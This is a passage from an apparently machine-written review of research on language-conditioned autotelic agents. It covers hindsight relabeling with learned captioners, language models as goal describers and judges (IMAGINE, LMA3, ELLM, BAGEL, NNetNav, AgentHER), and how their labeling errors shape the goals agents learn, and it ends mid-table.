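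Colas and colleagues want machines to go through a similar process. An agent should first learn from the language it hears, using what they call extractive models. If people often ask it to grasp red things, for example, its policy comes to represent color, because color helps it choose the right action. Language also contains hints about how to do things. Someone who has never seen a gharble can guess that "fry the gharble" involves oil and a pan. IMAGINE's reward function and DECSTR's goal generator are both extractive. But an agent with only extractive models depends on others for its sentences, so Colas and colleagues don't consider it autonomous.

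To become autonomous, the agent needs productive models, which generate language similar to what it has heard. Colas and colleagues found four kinds of these models in existing research. The examples below are set in Playground.

| Productive model | Example of what it produces | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner | "grasp red cat", after grasping one | relabels the episode |
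| Planner | "go to the water" | pursues it as a step toward a larger goal |
| Explainer | "the tree grew because it got water" | learns about causes by learning to explain |
| Goal generator | "grow green tree" | pursues it as a new goal |

An agent can benefit from producing language in two ways. It can generate a complete sentence that another part of the agent uses, as when a planner gives a subgoal to a policy. Colas and colleagues call this fully-formed inner speech. Learning to produce sentences can also change the agent's internal representations in ways that help it act, even if it never uses the sentences. They call this distributed inner speech.

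IMAGINE's word-swapping heuristic is their main example of a goal generator. The captioner is the model that takes over the describing partner's job.

### Training a captioner

IMAGINE's agent can already find true descriptions by using its reward function to test the goals on its list. This works with a few hundred sentences but becomes slow with a large language, and the agent can't find a description that isn't on the list. A captioner generates the description directly, so it doesn't need a list to search.

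The training data are the states in which episodes ended, paired with what the partner said about them. The captioner predicts each description one word at a time, and training minimizes

loss = −Σ_k log p(w_k | s_T, w_1, …, w_(k−1))

where w_k is the k-th word and s_T is the final state. The loss is low when the captioner gives a high probability to the words the partner used.

A captioner needs no negative examples, so it works better than IMAGINE's reward function when the partner leaves things out. If the partner says only "grasp red cat", the captioner learns to generate that description and little else.

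Once trained, the captioner can fill the role of the mapping m from states to goals that hindsight relabeling requires.

### Learning to describe from successes

*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin et al., 2019) trains a captioner without a partner. The agent moves around a grid with ten objects, which differ in size, shade, color and type. It receives an instruction such as "fetch a tiny light blue ball" and earns a reward if it picks up a matching object. The episode ends without a reward if the agent picks up the wrong object or takes 40 steps.

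Each success gives the agent a description of its behavior without extra labeling. If the agent earns a reward for "fetch a tiny light blue ball", that sentence describes what it has just done. The agent saves the sentence with the final state and trains its captioner on such pairs. When it later picks up the wrong object, the captioner describes that object, and the agent relabels the failed attempt with that description.

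In a separate test, the captioner's accuracy was about 20% after 1,000 pairs and 70% after 5,000. It also learned to describe some objects with combinations of features that were not in its training data, such as a large dark blue key.

In the main experiment, the agent began relabeling after 1,000 successes, when its learned captioner was right only about 18% of the time. An agent without relabeling succeeded in only about 10% of episodes after five million steps. An agent with a perfect relabeler quickly reached 40%, and the agent with the learned captioner did nearly as well, although the captioner's accuracy never went above 78%. These are averages over five seeds.

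The captioner and the policy improved together. The agent learned from relabeled failures how to fetch objects, so it succeeded more often, and those successes provided more training pairs for the captioner. Excluding episodes that ran out of time, successes made up about 10% of the stored steps when relabeling began, and relabeled failures made up 40%. By the end, successes made up 60% and relabeled failures 15%.

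The method works because naming an object in one's hand is easier than finding it and picking it up. The reviewer's explanation of IMAGINE is similar, that judging success is easier than achieving it. But the agent needs some successes before it can learn to describe anything, whereas an agent with a describing partner can learn from its failures right away. The captioner also can't produce instructions such as "do not pick the red ball" or "pick the red ball or the blue key", because a single final state doesn't show that either was the goal.

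### How mistakes enter the goal set

Cideron and colleagues also tested how well their method works with inaccurate descriptions. They started with perfect descriptions and changed each of the four features with a fixed probability. At 50%, only about 6% of the descriptions were entirely right (0.5⁴), yet agents did 80% as well as with perfect descriptions. Even at 80%, when only about one description in 600 was entirely right, agents did better than without relabeling. An agent can still learn something about size and type from a description with the wrong color.

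The paper is unclear about what happens to a wrong description. Its abstract says that a relabeled episode gets a positive reward, but in the pseudo-code the reward function checks the new goal. If that check is accurate, a wrong description would only add another failure, which does little harm. The benefit at 80% noise is easier to explain if the agents received the reward even when the description was wrong, since one correct description in 600 would give them little to learn from. *ETHER* (2023) restates the algorithm with a reward function for relabeled goals that may be perfect or learned, but an agent whose partner has left has only the learned kind.

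In Cideron and colleagues' noise test, the goals still came from the environment, so the test doesn't cover the greatest risk for an autotelic agent. In an IMAGINE-like agent, a wrong description could itself become a goal. Suppose a captioner replaces the partner after the first tenth of IMAGINE's 96,000 episodes and wrongly reports "grow red lamp" once in every 1,000 episodes. That is little noise for training the policy, but the captioner would make the mistake about 86 times by the end. IMAGINE adds every new sentence it hears to its known goals and never removes any, so nearly every error the captioner is prone to would become a known goal. The agent could then have known goals that it has never achieved, whereas an accurate partner guarantees that it has achieved each one at least once.

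One plausible safeguard is for the agent to adopt a description only after producing it several times in similar situations. Another is to train the captioner only on descriptions that someone has confirmed, as Cideron and colleagues do, so that it doesn't learn from its own errors. Their algorithm also waits to use the captioner until it does well enough on held-out examples. In their grid, however, using it from the start made no difference to the final success rate.

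Another option is to check each label with a second model. *AgentHER*, which relabels the failures of language-model agents, reduced the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9% by discarding badly flawed attempts and requiring two different models to agree. Agents trained on these labels did slightly better than agents trained on labels that one model had checked twice. A second check might help a self-describing agent less, because its captioner and its reward function would have learned from the same partner and might share the same mistakes.

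### Learning about drums by describing them

In *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition*, Yan, Carnevale and colleagues (2022) tested whether learning to describe things also helps an agent act. They used a three-dimensional virtual house where an agent can move objects and answer questions. They had about two billion images of people playing there, and paid crowd workers to describe 78,000 of the images.

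The captioner wrote its own descriptions of the other images to learn from them. In one version of the method, a second network reconstructed each image from its description. Training favored descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions and resembled human-written sentences. This worked as well as having three times as many human descriptions.

The researchers then removed every description of a drum from the data and added back 585 of them. The captioner mentioned a drum for about 70% of the images that contained one, compared with just over 20% for a captioner trained only on human descriptions.

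Next, they stopped training the captioner and trained an agent to copy recorded human behavior, leaving out 9,344 interactions in which someone gave an instruction about a drum. While learning to act, the agent also had to reproduce the captioner's descriptions of what it saw and judge whether a description matched the scene. When asked to lift a drum or say what color a drum was, it did about 70% as well as an agent trained with the missing interactions. An agent trained without the captioning tasks did poorly. With only 150 drum descriptions, the agent trained with the captioning tasks did about as well on the color questions and slightly worse at lifting.

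This is good evidence for distributed inner speech, since the agent improved at tasks with drums without ever practicing them. But the captioner described images rather than what the agent had done, although Colas and colleagues list the study under captioners of trajectories. The agent also set no goals of its own. The study shows that learning to describe objects can help an agent handle them, but not that an agent can replace a partner who comments on its behavior.

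### Inner speech while acting

Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, tested something closer to talking oneself through a task. Their system, MIMIC, learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. A pretrained model watches the recordings in groups of eight and describes what is distinctive about each, as if from the demonstrator's point of view. MIMIC turns these descriptions into vectors and learns to generate similar vectors from what it has recently seen. As it acts, it periodically generates a new vector, which influences its next actions.

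In a box-aligning task, a robot arm's success rate rose from 66% without inner speech to 80% with it. With other settings, success was 72%, but the robot's behavior was more varied. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, the average score with a simulated human partner rose from 116 to 152. The robot results may somewhat overstate the benefit, because Trivedi and colleagues report the settings that gave the highest success and the most variety.

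Replacing the inner speech with random vectors worked less well than MIMIC but still better than no inner speech. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on language. A random vector may help by making the system commit to one way of doing the task when the demonstrations show several.

A person can also steer MIMIC by giving it a starting description, such as one about approaching the box diagonally. GPT-4o rated how well the resulting behavior matched such descriptions, and the average scores were about 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5. But the descriptions in this test also came from a pretrained model, so human ratings would be more convincing.

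### The teachability checklist

Sigaud and colleagues offer a broader way to judge these agents. From research on children and tutors, they drew up a list of 19 properties that a teachable agent and its tutoring should have. They rate IMAGINE as follows:

| Rating | Properties |
|---|---|
| Yes (5) | sets its own goals; keeps learning new things; learns new tasks from few examples; responds to social signals; shows the tutor what it can do by acting |
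| Preliminary (3) | masters language; has help suited to its level; learns from what the tutor says |
| No (11) | breaks tasks into parts; recognizes when someone is teaching; learns by watching; models the tutor; internalizes social signals; infers why the tutor did or said something; has a tutor who keeps it motivated; has a tutor who models it; learns from demonstrations made for teaching; learns from a tutor's actions more generally; tells the tutor what it has understood |

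Some of these ratings are generous. IMAGINE gets the highest rating for open-ended learning, although its world has only 256 achievable goals in the partner's language.

The checklist's rating for internalization is confusing because it gives IMAGINE no credit, even though Sigaud and colleagues' text describes IMAGINE as internalizing social language and the 2022 proposal treats it as an agent that has internalized language production. The only agent that gets credit is the block-building agent from *Help Me Explore*, because it remembers goals that its partner proposed and practices them alone, but it uses no language. Remembering a partner's goals and learning to talk like the partner are different abilities. IMAGINE has the first, since it stores the partner's sentences and pursues them later as goals. It has only part of the second, because it can recombine sentences into new goals but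 can't describe what it has just done.

### Why did the partner say that?

IMAGINE's agent also never considers why its partner said something. Its scripted partner gives exhaustive descriptions, so there is nothing to work out, but people are selective. If a parent says "you picked up the red one" when a child has a choice of cats, the child can infer that color matters. If the parent doesn't mention that the child is also standing in a corner, the child doesn't conclude that this is false, but IMAGINE's agent would if it knew the sentence. A model of the partner could therefore help the agent interpret omissions and learn what the partner cares about.

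Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a learner that makes inferences of this kind. It plays simple video games without knowing the rules and receives a message from an earlier player. It considers many possible sets of rules, each written as a program T, and updates its beliefs from its own experience E and the message L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

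The term P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed the rules in T would write the message L. The learner estimates it by giving the rules to a language model and calculating how likely the model would be to write exactly those words as advice. If the message warns against yellow objects, rules under which yellow objects kill the player become more probable. The learner can also use the same language model to write advice for the next player, by giving it the rules the learner now thinks most likely.

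In simulations and experiments with 120 people, advice reduced risky behavior and sped up important discoveries for both people and the learner. The learner also chooses its own subgoals, partly by looking for events about which its possible rules give different predictions. But the game defines winning, and the messages are advice written after a game, not comments on what the learner is doing. A similar agent with a partner that describes its behavior could try to infer what the partner finds interesting from which facts the partner mentions and which it leaves out.

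### Experiments and analogies

Support for the claims in the Vygotskian proposal varies widely. Several experiments, including those with IMAGINE, show that language can help agents generalize to new combinations of words. Cideron and colleagues show that an agent can learn to relabel its failures, and Yan and colleagues show that learning to describe objects can help with new tasks. Each result comes from a different agent, and the agents in the Cideron and Yan studies did not choose their own goals.

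The developmental sequence is still mostly an analogy, because none of these agents learns to talk with a partner, then to itself aloud, and finally to itself silently. MIMIC comes closest, because it learns to generate compressed versions of descriptions that another model wrote. But Trivedi and colleagues designed the compression into the system, and they say that MIMIC draws on theories of inner speech but don't claim that it works as people do.

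Colas and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that inner speech could let an agent's modules exchange information, recall memories and imagine possible futures, and that this might be the beginning of an "artificial mental life". They support this with philosophical work on human thought and one early system in which pretrained models exchange information in words. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) also draws on Vygotsky but is more skeptical about current language models. It argues that they use language without using it to represent things, and that people would have to teach them to think with symbols. Although this is an argument rather than an experimental result, it is a reason to be careful about treating fluent self-description as evidence of thought.

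Supporters of the approach accept that much is missing. Sigaud and colleagues call these agents first steps and suggest combining their abilities, though even a combined agent, they say, would lack most of the social inference on their list. Colas and colleagues say that only a few systems produce their own language, each for a narrow purpose. This is a reasonable defense of a research program, but it would be more persuasive if someone had combined even two of the abilities. A captioner that works well when the environment supplies the goals may cause problems when its mistakes become goals.

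A fairly small experiment could test this. A partner would describe an IMAGINE-like agent's behavior for the first tenth of training and then leave, as in one of IMAGINE's own tests. Some agents would then continue with only their reward function, while others would also have a captioner trained on the partner's descriptions. Researchers could count how many new goals the captioner added and how many of these were impossible, and check whether agents with a captioner learned more.

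Most recent work on relabeling doesn't address this question, because the describer is a pretrained model that already knows the language. This is true of *AgentHER*, the robot system by Xu and colleagues, and *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026). In the last of these, a pretrained model writes a new instruction for the agent's whole route, and the system checks that it fits the route. The agents in these systems learn to follow the descriptions but not to produce them.

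## Language models in the partner's place

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) used a pretrained language model as the partner for an agent called LMA3. They argue that people get most of their goals from one another, so an agent that learns alone is unlikely to find goals that people care about. But current agents need too many episodes to learn from a person in real time. A person could hardly comment on 96,000 episodes, and a script can describe only what its programmers thought of. A language model can comment on that many, and it has already learned from ordinary text what people call things. The researchers therefore use it as a rough substitute for human interests and common sense.

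The model does more than IMAGINE's partner did:

| Job | In IMAGINE | In LMA3 |
|---|---|---|
| Describing what the agent did | a script | a language model |
| Judging whether a goal has been achieved | a classifier that the agent trains | the same language model, with a second prompt |
| Composing new goals | swapping words | the same language model, with a third prompt |
| Acting | a neural network | stored lists of actions |

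### A kitchen made of text

LMA3's agent acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It types commands such as "slice yellow potato" and reads what happens. The game has 143 commands, of which 30 to 50 are possible at any moment. Each episode lasts 25 steps and starts with the kitchen in the same state, and the same actions always have the same results.

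In the first episode, the agent acts at random. Afterward, the language model (the early 2023 version of ChatGPT) receives the full record of the episode and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, with the step at which it first achieved each one. The list can include goals the agent wasn't pursuing. If the agent picks up the knife at step 6, slices a yellow potato at step 9 and roasts it at step 14, the model might list "pick up the knife", "slice a yellow potato" and "cook a yellow ingredient" with those step numbers. IMAGINE's partner would have described only the final state.

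In the second prompt, the model receives the same record and a list of goals, and must identify which goals the agent achieved. The list includes any goals the agent was trying to reach and the descriptions the model has just written, so this step can catch descriptions that the record doesn't support.

A description that passes becomes a known goal, and the agent stores every action from the start of the episode to the step that achieved the goal. If it already has a list of actions for that goal, it keeps the shorter list. To slice a yellow potato again, it repeats the nine stored actions. This works only because the kitchen never changes. Colas and colleagues chose this simple method to save calls to the model, and they say that skills that carry over to new situations are outside the paper's scope.

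For the first 4,000 episodes, the agent picks at random from the goals it knows. After that, the language model composes a new goal at the start of each episode. It receives the record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent can already reach, and combines two to four of these goals into a more ambitious one. For instance, it might propose a meal of fried potato and roasted apple served on a dining chair, and break this down into frying the potato, cooking the apple and putting both on the chair.

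The agent then runs the stored actions for each part in turn. It recorded these actions in an untouched kitchen, so some may no longer work once it has moved things around. In a fifth of episodes it cuts the last part short, and it fills any remaining steps with random actions, favoring those it has rarely tried. This gives the model new behavior to describe.

Whether LMA3 is autotelic after the first 4,000 episodes depends on whether the language model counts as part of the agent. The part that acts no longer chooses its goals, but Colas and colleagues include the language model in the agent, and the combined system does set its own goals.

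### What the agents learned

The researchers wrote 69 test goals, such as "fry the red apple" and "open the fridge", and did not show them to the agents. They compared LMA3 with three reduced versions and with a baseline that trained directly on the 69 goals and used a program that detected them perfectly. They averaged each result over five seeds.

| Version | Success on the test goals |
|---|---|
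| Full LMA3 | 98% |
| Without the elaborate example descriptions | 99% |
| Without those examples or composed goals | 98% |
| Without those examples or step-by-step reasoning | 96% |
| Trained directly on the test goals | 100% |

The 98% shows that the agents had achieved nearly every test goal at some point, but not that they could achieve them all on request. At the end of training, the researchers ran the perfect detector over all the agents' stored actions and labeled every test goal it found. Success was lower before this step because the model had sometimes described something else when the agents achieved a goal.

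The language model doesn't describe everything the agent achieves, but its omissions do less harm than they would in IMAGINE. LMA3 stores only successes, so it never treats a missing description as evidence of failure. An omission deprives the agent of one goal but doesn't corrupt its test for that goal.

The test can't show whether composing goals is useful, because agents that never composed any did just as well. The researchers looked for that benefit in the variety of goals instead. LMA3 collected about 9,000 different descriptions in 10,000 episodes. Many of these must be near-duplicates, since "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two. The researchers therefore also grouped goals by their first word and applied a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

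D = (Σ_s p_s^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here p_s is the share of goals that start with word s, and q controls how much common words count. With q = 0, D is the number of different first words. As q approaches 1, rare words count for less. If an agent uses four verbs equally often, D is 4 with either q = 0 or q = 1. If one verb accounts for 97% of its goals and three others for 1% each, D is 4 with q = 0 but about 1.2 with q = 1.

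Composed goals increased diversity slightly, and better example descriptions in the prompt increased it the most. Removing the instruction to reason step by step sharply reduced diversity.

Colas and colleagues also argue that IMAGINE would do worse than their baseline in this kitchen, because its word-swapping would produce either goals already on the list of 69 or nonsense such as "open the parsley". This is probably right, but they did not run the comparison.

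The experiments took about 550,000 calls to the model and cost about $4,400 in total. One run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240, or 2.4 cents per episode. The researchers estimate that a neural network able to handle changing situations would need about a million episodes, which would have cost more than $22,000 per run at 2023 prices. They suggest training smaller models to take over the describing and judging.

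### How often the model misjudges

To measure the model's mistakes, the researchers judged 100 records themselves and found that the agent had achieved the goal in 56. The model missed 9% of these successes. It also accepted 9% of the failures, but that is only about four mistakes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

The effect of a 9% error rate depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the model writes 1,000 descriptions and 900 are true. The check passes 819 true descriptions and 9 false ones, so only about 1% of those that pass are false. Now suppose the agent tries a hard composed goal 1,000 times and succeeds in 100. The check passes 91 successes and 81 failures, so almost half of the attempts that pass are failures. The 1% is optimistic because it assumes that the two prompts make unrelated mistakes, but both use the same model, which may misread a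 record the same way twice.

LMA3 also has no way to discard a false success. Because the agent keeps the shortest list of actions for each goal, a false success can replace a real one. If the model wrongly reports that the agent had sliced a potato by step 3, the agent will keep those three actions instead of the nine that work. In IMAGINE, an exhaustive partner would eventually correct such a mistake by leaving the goal out of its descriptions.

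A wrong step number can do similar damage. In one example the researchers wrote to show the model how to answer, the agent cuts a potato at step 85, but the sample answer says it had cut the potato by step 84. An agent that stored its actions only up to step 84 would end up holding an uncut potato.

The paper's success rates for goals that agents discovered themselves also come from this check, so they include its errors. These rates are now mainly of historical interest, since far more capable models have replaced the 2023 model. But a better model doesn't remove the need to correct false successes.

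### What the model finds interesting

LMA3's describer mentions only some of what happens in a 25-step episode, which contains more than ten things it could describe. The researchers prompt it for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals". What counts as interesting depends on the model's training and on a few examples they wrote.

In the simpler version of the prompt, those examples include descriptions such as "roast a white onion". Colas and colleagues say they replaced 11 of these with 11 more elaborate ones (their appendix prints ten), such as "use the oven for the second time" and "open three containers". The agents then found many more distinct goals, and more of these goals combined or repeated actions. They also used general words such as "ingredient" somewhat more often. A few lines of advice thus changed what the agents pursued over thousands of episodes. That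 makes the method easy to steer, but it also weakens the paper's claim that LMA3 needs no input from humans or engineers.

A prompt that asks for impressive goals also encourages descriptions that exaggerate what the agent did. For example, one goal that LMA3 collected was to tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer. If the agent moved the knife there by chance, "tidy up the kitchen" gives it too much credit. The description then becomes a goal, and the same model later decides whether the agent has achieved it, so an agent could count as having tidied the kitchen after moving one knife. The researchers measured false descriptions but not exaggerated ones.

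The composed goals had the opposite problem, since nearly all of them were recipes that differed only in their ingredients or in properties such as being colorful or vegetarian. The narrow environment, which Colas and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because descriptions of the same kitchen produced goals such as wasting food and packing potatoes into the dishwasher. When asked for a creative plan in a kitchen, the model may have suggested what people usually do there.

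It is therefore uncertain how well LMA3's goals reflect human interests. The researchers wrote the test goals themselves, mostly by pairing each action with each object, and they leave it to future work to ask people what they think of the skills the agents learn.

### ELLM

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) introduced ELLM in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. In this method, the language model instead proposes goals before the agent acts, and a separate captioner describes what each action did. The agent earns a reward when the caption is similar enough to one of the proposed goals.

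At each step, the model receives a short text about what the agent can see and what it is carrying, and suggests several goals, g_1 to g_k. A pretrained encoder turns these goals and the caption c into vectors. The reward is

r = max_i sim(c, g_i) if this is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The model can suggest anything, but the agent can earn a reward only for things the captioner can describe. The captioner therefore determines which goals count, even though it never proposes any.

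Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. They enlarged the agent's set of actions to 260 combinations of verbs and nouns, many of them absurd, such as "drink furnace". They then sorted the model's suggestions and the goals that earned rewards:

| Kind of goal | Example | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|---|
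| Sensible | chop a tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation | make a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | build a house | 5.0% | 0% |

The captioner filtered out impossible goals because it never described the agent as achieving them. But about a third of rewarded goals went against common sense. The main experiments used a hard-coded captioner that named the action, so the agent was rewarded for trying an action in front of the right object, even if the attempt failed. For example, it could earn a reward for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe, which does nothing.

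Even so, the agents reached about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents that only looked for new experiences reached fewer than three, and agents with perfect knowledge of the valid goals reached about nine. Part of ELLM's success may come from its prompt, because six of the ten sensible actions that earned the agents rewards appeared there as examples. In a preliminary test with only two example goals, the share of sensible suggestions fell to 34.1%, but the agents did about as well. So the model wasn't just repeating the examples, and agents can make progress even when most suggestions are poor.

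ELLM also had to avoid rewarding the same goal repeatedly. If the language model keeps suggesting "chop a tree", the agent can keep collecting rewards for chopping trees. Du and colleagues removed any suggestion the agent had already achieved in the same episode and found this filter essential. Useful goals that the model never suggests are harder to fix. For example, it never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which players need to mine stone.

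The researchers also trained a captioner on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. With this captioner, the reward function missed 11% of achievements on average. It missed "chop grass" every time, because people described the result, collecting a sapling, and the encoder didn't rate the two phrases as similar. False rewards were also common, especially between achievements that shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". In a test with three seeds, agents using this captioner still did fairly well, though worse than with the hard-coded one.

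A second set of experiments, in a simulated house, shows more directly how the model's preferences can differ from people's. The agent had to put away five misplaced objects, and a survey of crowd workers determined the correct places. Across four rooms, the model correctly rejected 88% to 94% of wrong places but recognized only 50% to 88% of right ones. Some of the answers counted as errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table. An agent rewarded for following the model learns to tidy a room the way the model prefers, which may not be what its owner wants.

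ELLM's agent has less choice of goals than LMA3's. The language model generates a new list of goals at every step, and the agent earns a reward for achieving any of them. A version of the agent that doesn't receive the list and learns only from the rewards did about as well in Crafter as the version that does. ELLM thus uses goals mainly to guide exploration. Colas and colleagues add that ELLM can reward only goals that can be verified from a single moment, whereas LMA3 can check goals that depend on several, such as using the oven twice.

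### From goals to training data

Most later work still uses a model to describe behavior, but the agent no longer chooses its own goals. A language model describes a finished attempt, and the description is paired with the actions to train an agent to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues' Craftax agent (2025) is an exception because it draws its later goals at random from the model's descriptions.

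*BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to agents that use websites and other software. The agent first explores without instructions, and a language model writes an instruction that fits what the agent did. The agent then tries to follow that instruction, and the model writes a new one to fit the new attempt. This repeats for up to five rounds, or until the model, given a separate prompt, judges that the instruction matches the agent's actions. One model, PaLM 2, does all of these jobs.

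The rounds gradually change what the agent does. If p_k(τ) is the probability of a record τ after k rounds, then

p_k(τ) = Σ_(τ′, g) p_(k−1)(τ′) × p_label(g | τ′) × p_agent(τ | g)

The second factor is the probability that the model describes the earlier record τ′ with instruction g, and the third is the probability that an agent following g produces τ. Behavior becomes more common if it is easy to describe and easy to repeat from its description. Aimless clicking tends to disappear, but useful behavior that the model describes poorly may disappear too.

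The finished pairs of instructions and records serve as examples in the agent's prompt. On ten web tasks, they raised the average score from 46.8 to 61.0 out of 100, or to 53.0 if the model described each record only once. Many of the pairs were still wrong, and removing those whose actions didn't carry out the instruction raised scores by another seven points. In another test, though, much of the benefit came from seeing valid actions, whatever the description said. Records paired with the wrong instructions still helped compared with giving no examples, and correct pairing added only 0.8 points.

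BAGEL's goals also sometimes lacked variety. Every example it produced for a flight-booking site involved a flight in December, while the test covered flights throughout the year. The researchers suggest starting from more varied exploration.

Their next system, *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), tries to do that by giving the exploring model a different imagined user each time. It also uses descriptions to decide when to stop exploring. After every four actions, a language model writes an instruction that would explain everything the agent has done so far. If a language model given another prompt judges that the instruction doesn't fit, the episode ends. The reasoning is that a complex task usually consists of simpler ones, so an agent partway through a useful task should already have completed a simpler one that can be described. This avoids a lot of wasted exploration, but it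 also cuts off any task whose first few steps look pointless.

NNetNav collected more than 10,000 examples from 20 websites. Training a small model on examples from WebArena, a set of test websites, raised the share of WebArena's tasks it completed from 1.0% to 16.3%. In 2024 this matched the best result for systems trained without human supervision. The instructions on each site fell into 21 to 25 kinds on average. Their diversity, calculated with the measure used for LMA3 and q = 1, was 13.5 for WebArena's sites and 16.2 for live ones.

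Murty and colleagues say that exploring first and writing the instruction afterward makes every instruction feasible by definition. The instruction then describes something the agent has already done, whereas a model that works from a site's front page might write an instruction to delete a post the agent has no right to delete. But the instruction is guaranteed to be feasible only if the description is true, and the same language model explores the site, writes the instructions and judges them.

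In *OS-Genesis* (2024), a model such as GPT-4o sees the screen before and after a single action and describes what happened as a small task, such as "click the dropdown to display options". It then guesses at the action's purpose by inventing a larger task that might include it, such as changing an application's settings. Nobody has shown that this larger task is possible, so it lacks the main advantage of a description.

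None of these three systems lets the agent choose its own goals. In NNetNav, one model explores freely, but the agent that learns from its behavior only receives training data.

### AgentHER and the independent check

*AgentHER* reuses failed attempts, which most training methods discard. It first sorts the failures by type and drops those with no usable results or with serious reasoning errors. One model then writes new requests to fit the remaining attempts, and a second model checks them. Both models must be sufficiently confident in a request, and the first gets up to three tries.

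In the main web experiment, an older model made 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts on one set of WebArena tasks, and the trained agents were tested on 200 other tasks. Across two benchmarks and four models, adding the relabeled failures raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points compared with training on successes alone. The table shows how labels that human reviewers judged false affected one small model in the web experiment.

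| Training data | False labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models must accept each label | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| The same model judges twice | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| One model judges once | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No minimum confidence | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Random requests instead of fitting ones | not measured | 20.4% |
| Successful attempts only | none relabeled | 17.8% |

The minimum confidence level makes the biggest difference to accuracy, but reviewers found that 38.7% of the web labels it rejected were valid. The benefit of a second model is less certain. Reviewers rejected about 10 of the 169 labels that one model had accepted and about 4 of the 137 that two models had accepted, a difference that could be due to chance. The second benchmark showed a similar difference, with 92.3% of labels valid for one model and 96.0% for two.

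Training on random requests also beats training on successes alone, much as mismatched instructions helped in BAGEL. Well-fitting requests add another 6.1 points, so the accuracy of the descriptions matters in this experiment.

The method also gets negative examples without extra work, because the agent failed the original request. Training can therefore teach the agent that its actions fit the new request better than the old one. Success was 2.5 points lower without this comparison. IMAGINE had to infer its negative examples from the partner's silence, whereas here the task shows that the attempt failed.

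An accurate label can still make an agent look more successful than it was, because the easiest way to relabel a failure as a success is to drop the requirements the agent didn't meet. In one published example, the agent had to find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that had a vegan menu and was open late on Sundays. The new request was only for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. An agent trained on many examples relabeled this way practices easier tasks and gets little practice at the requirements it failed to meet.

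Another example suggests that two models can agree on a mistake. The agent had to search a software project for a user's open issues that nobody had updated for 30 days. It found 11 open issues, and a filter showed that 8 were recent. It then reported 8 open issues and no old ones, although by its own count three should have been old. The new request asks for all open issues. Both models accepted it because the record contains all 11, but the agent's final answer mentions only 8.

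Relabeling 3,000 attempts cost $2.98, or about a tenth of a cent each, compared with the 2.4 cents LMA3 paid per episode. The figure relies on bulk discounts and excludes the cost of making the attempts. Repeating the process with the improved agent raised success from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%, a much smaller gain the second time. The share of failures that could be relabeled also fell with each round.

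These results come from a single-author preprint that uses models much weaker than the best of 2026. The method also uses the rewritten requests as training data, without letting the agent choose one as a goal and try it.

### Robots and video

For robots, the describing model has to work from images. Murty et al. mention two earlier projects, Xiao et al. (2022) and Sumers et al. (2023), that used pretrained captioning models to label agents' behavior after the fact. In 2023, Colas et al. thought that extending LMA3 to a visual world such as Minecraft would have to wait, because no openly available model could describe recordings in an open-ended way, and even the best private ones needed extra training to judge success in a particular environment.

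By 2026, Xu and colleagues' robot arm was learning from a video model's descriptions of its failed attempts, but it still followed commands. A robot version of LMA3 would have to choose goals from such descriptions itself and try to reach them. It couldn't rely on replaying stored actions, because a real kitchen changes between attempts. It would also have to handle false successes differently, because repeating one in a text game only wastes a few of LMA3's steps, while a robot that wrongly records the stove as off could do real damage.

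## How far the partner's words bound and steer the agent's goals

A language model can describe behavior in words that no programmer chose, but IMAGINE's agents have only the words their scripted partner has used. This limits their goals in three ways. An agent can't name a goal that requires a word it has never heard. It can't build a kind of sentence it has never heard, even from familiar words. And it can build some sentences without knowing what would make them true.

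### Counting the goals that substitution can reach

Swapping words produces a limited number of sentences. Suppose a sentence has n positions, and k_i words are interchangeable in position i. Counting the original, substitution can produce at most

k_1 × k_2 × … × k_n

sentences. With two verbs, two colors and two objects, the limit is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

A single round of one-word swaps produces fewer, because it changes only one word per sentence. From "grasp red lion", one round reaches "grow red lion", "grasp green lion" and "grasp red tree", which makes four of the eight with the original. A second round would start from these new sentences and add the three that differ from the original by two words, such as "grow green lion". A third would add "grow green tree".

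IMAGINE builds new goals only from known goals, and an imagined goal becomes known only if the partner describes it. An agent whose partner says little may therefore imagine few goals. If the partner has said only "grasp red lion" and its three one-word variations, the published steps produce nothing new, because the only template is "grasp red lion" and the agent already knows every variation of it.

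Larger vocabularies widen the gap. If each of three positions has ten interchangeable words, the partner could show this in just 28 sentences (one original and nine variations for each position). Repeated rounds of word substitution could then produce all 1,000 possible sentences, but they could not add an eleventh word or a fourth position.

In Playground, the partner describes so many of the achievable goals that one round of the heuristic reaches nearly all the rest. Colas and colleagues don't give a total, but their figures imply 328 sentences, of which the partner describes 192 (256 minus the 64 it withholds) and the heuristic adds 136. Of these, 248 are achievable (the 192 described goals and 56 of the imagined ones), which is every achievable goal except the eight that contain "flower".

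Counting the sentences in the paper's grammar and lists gives almost the same result:

| Pattern | Described | Imagined | Total |
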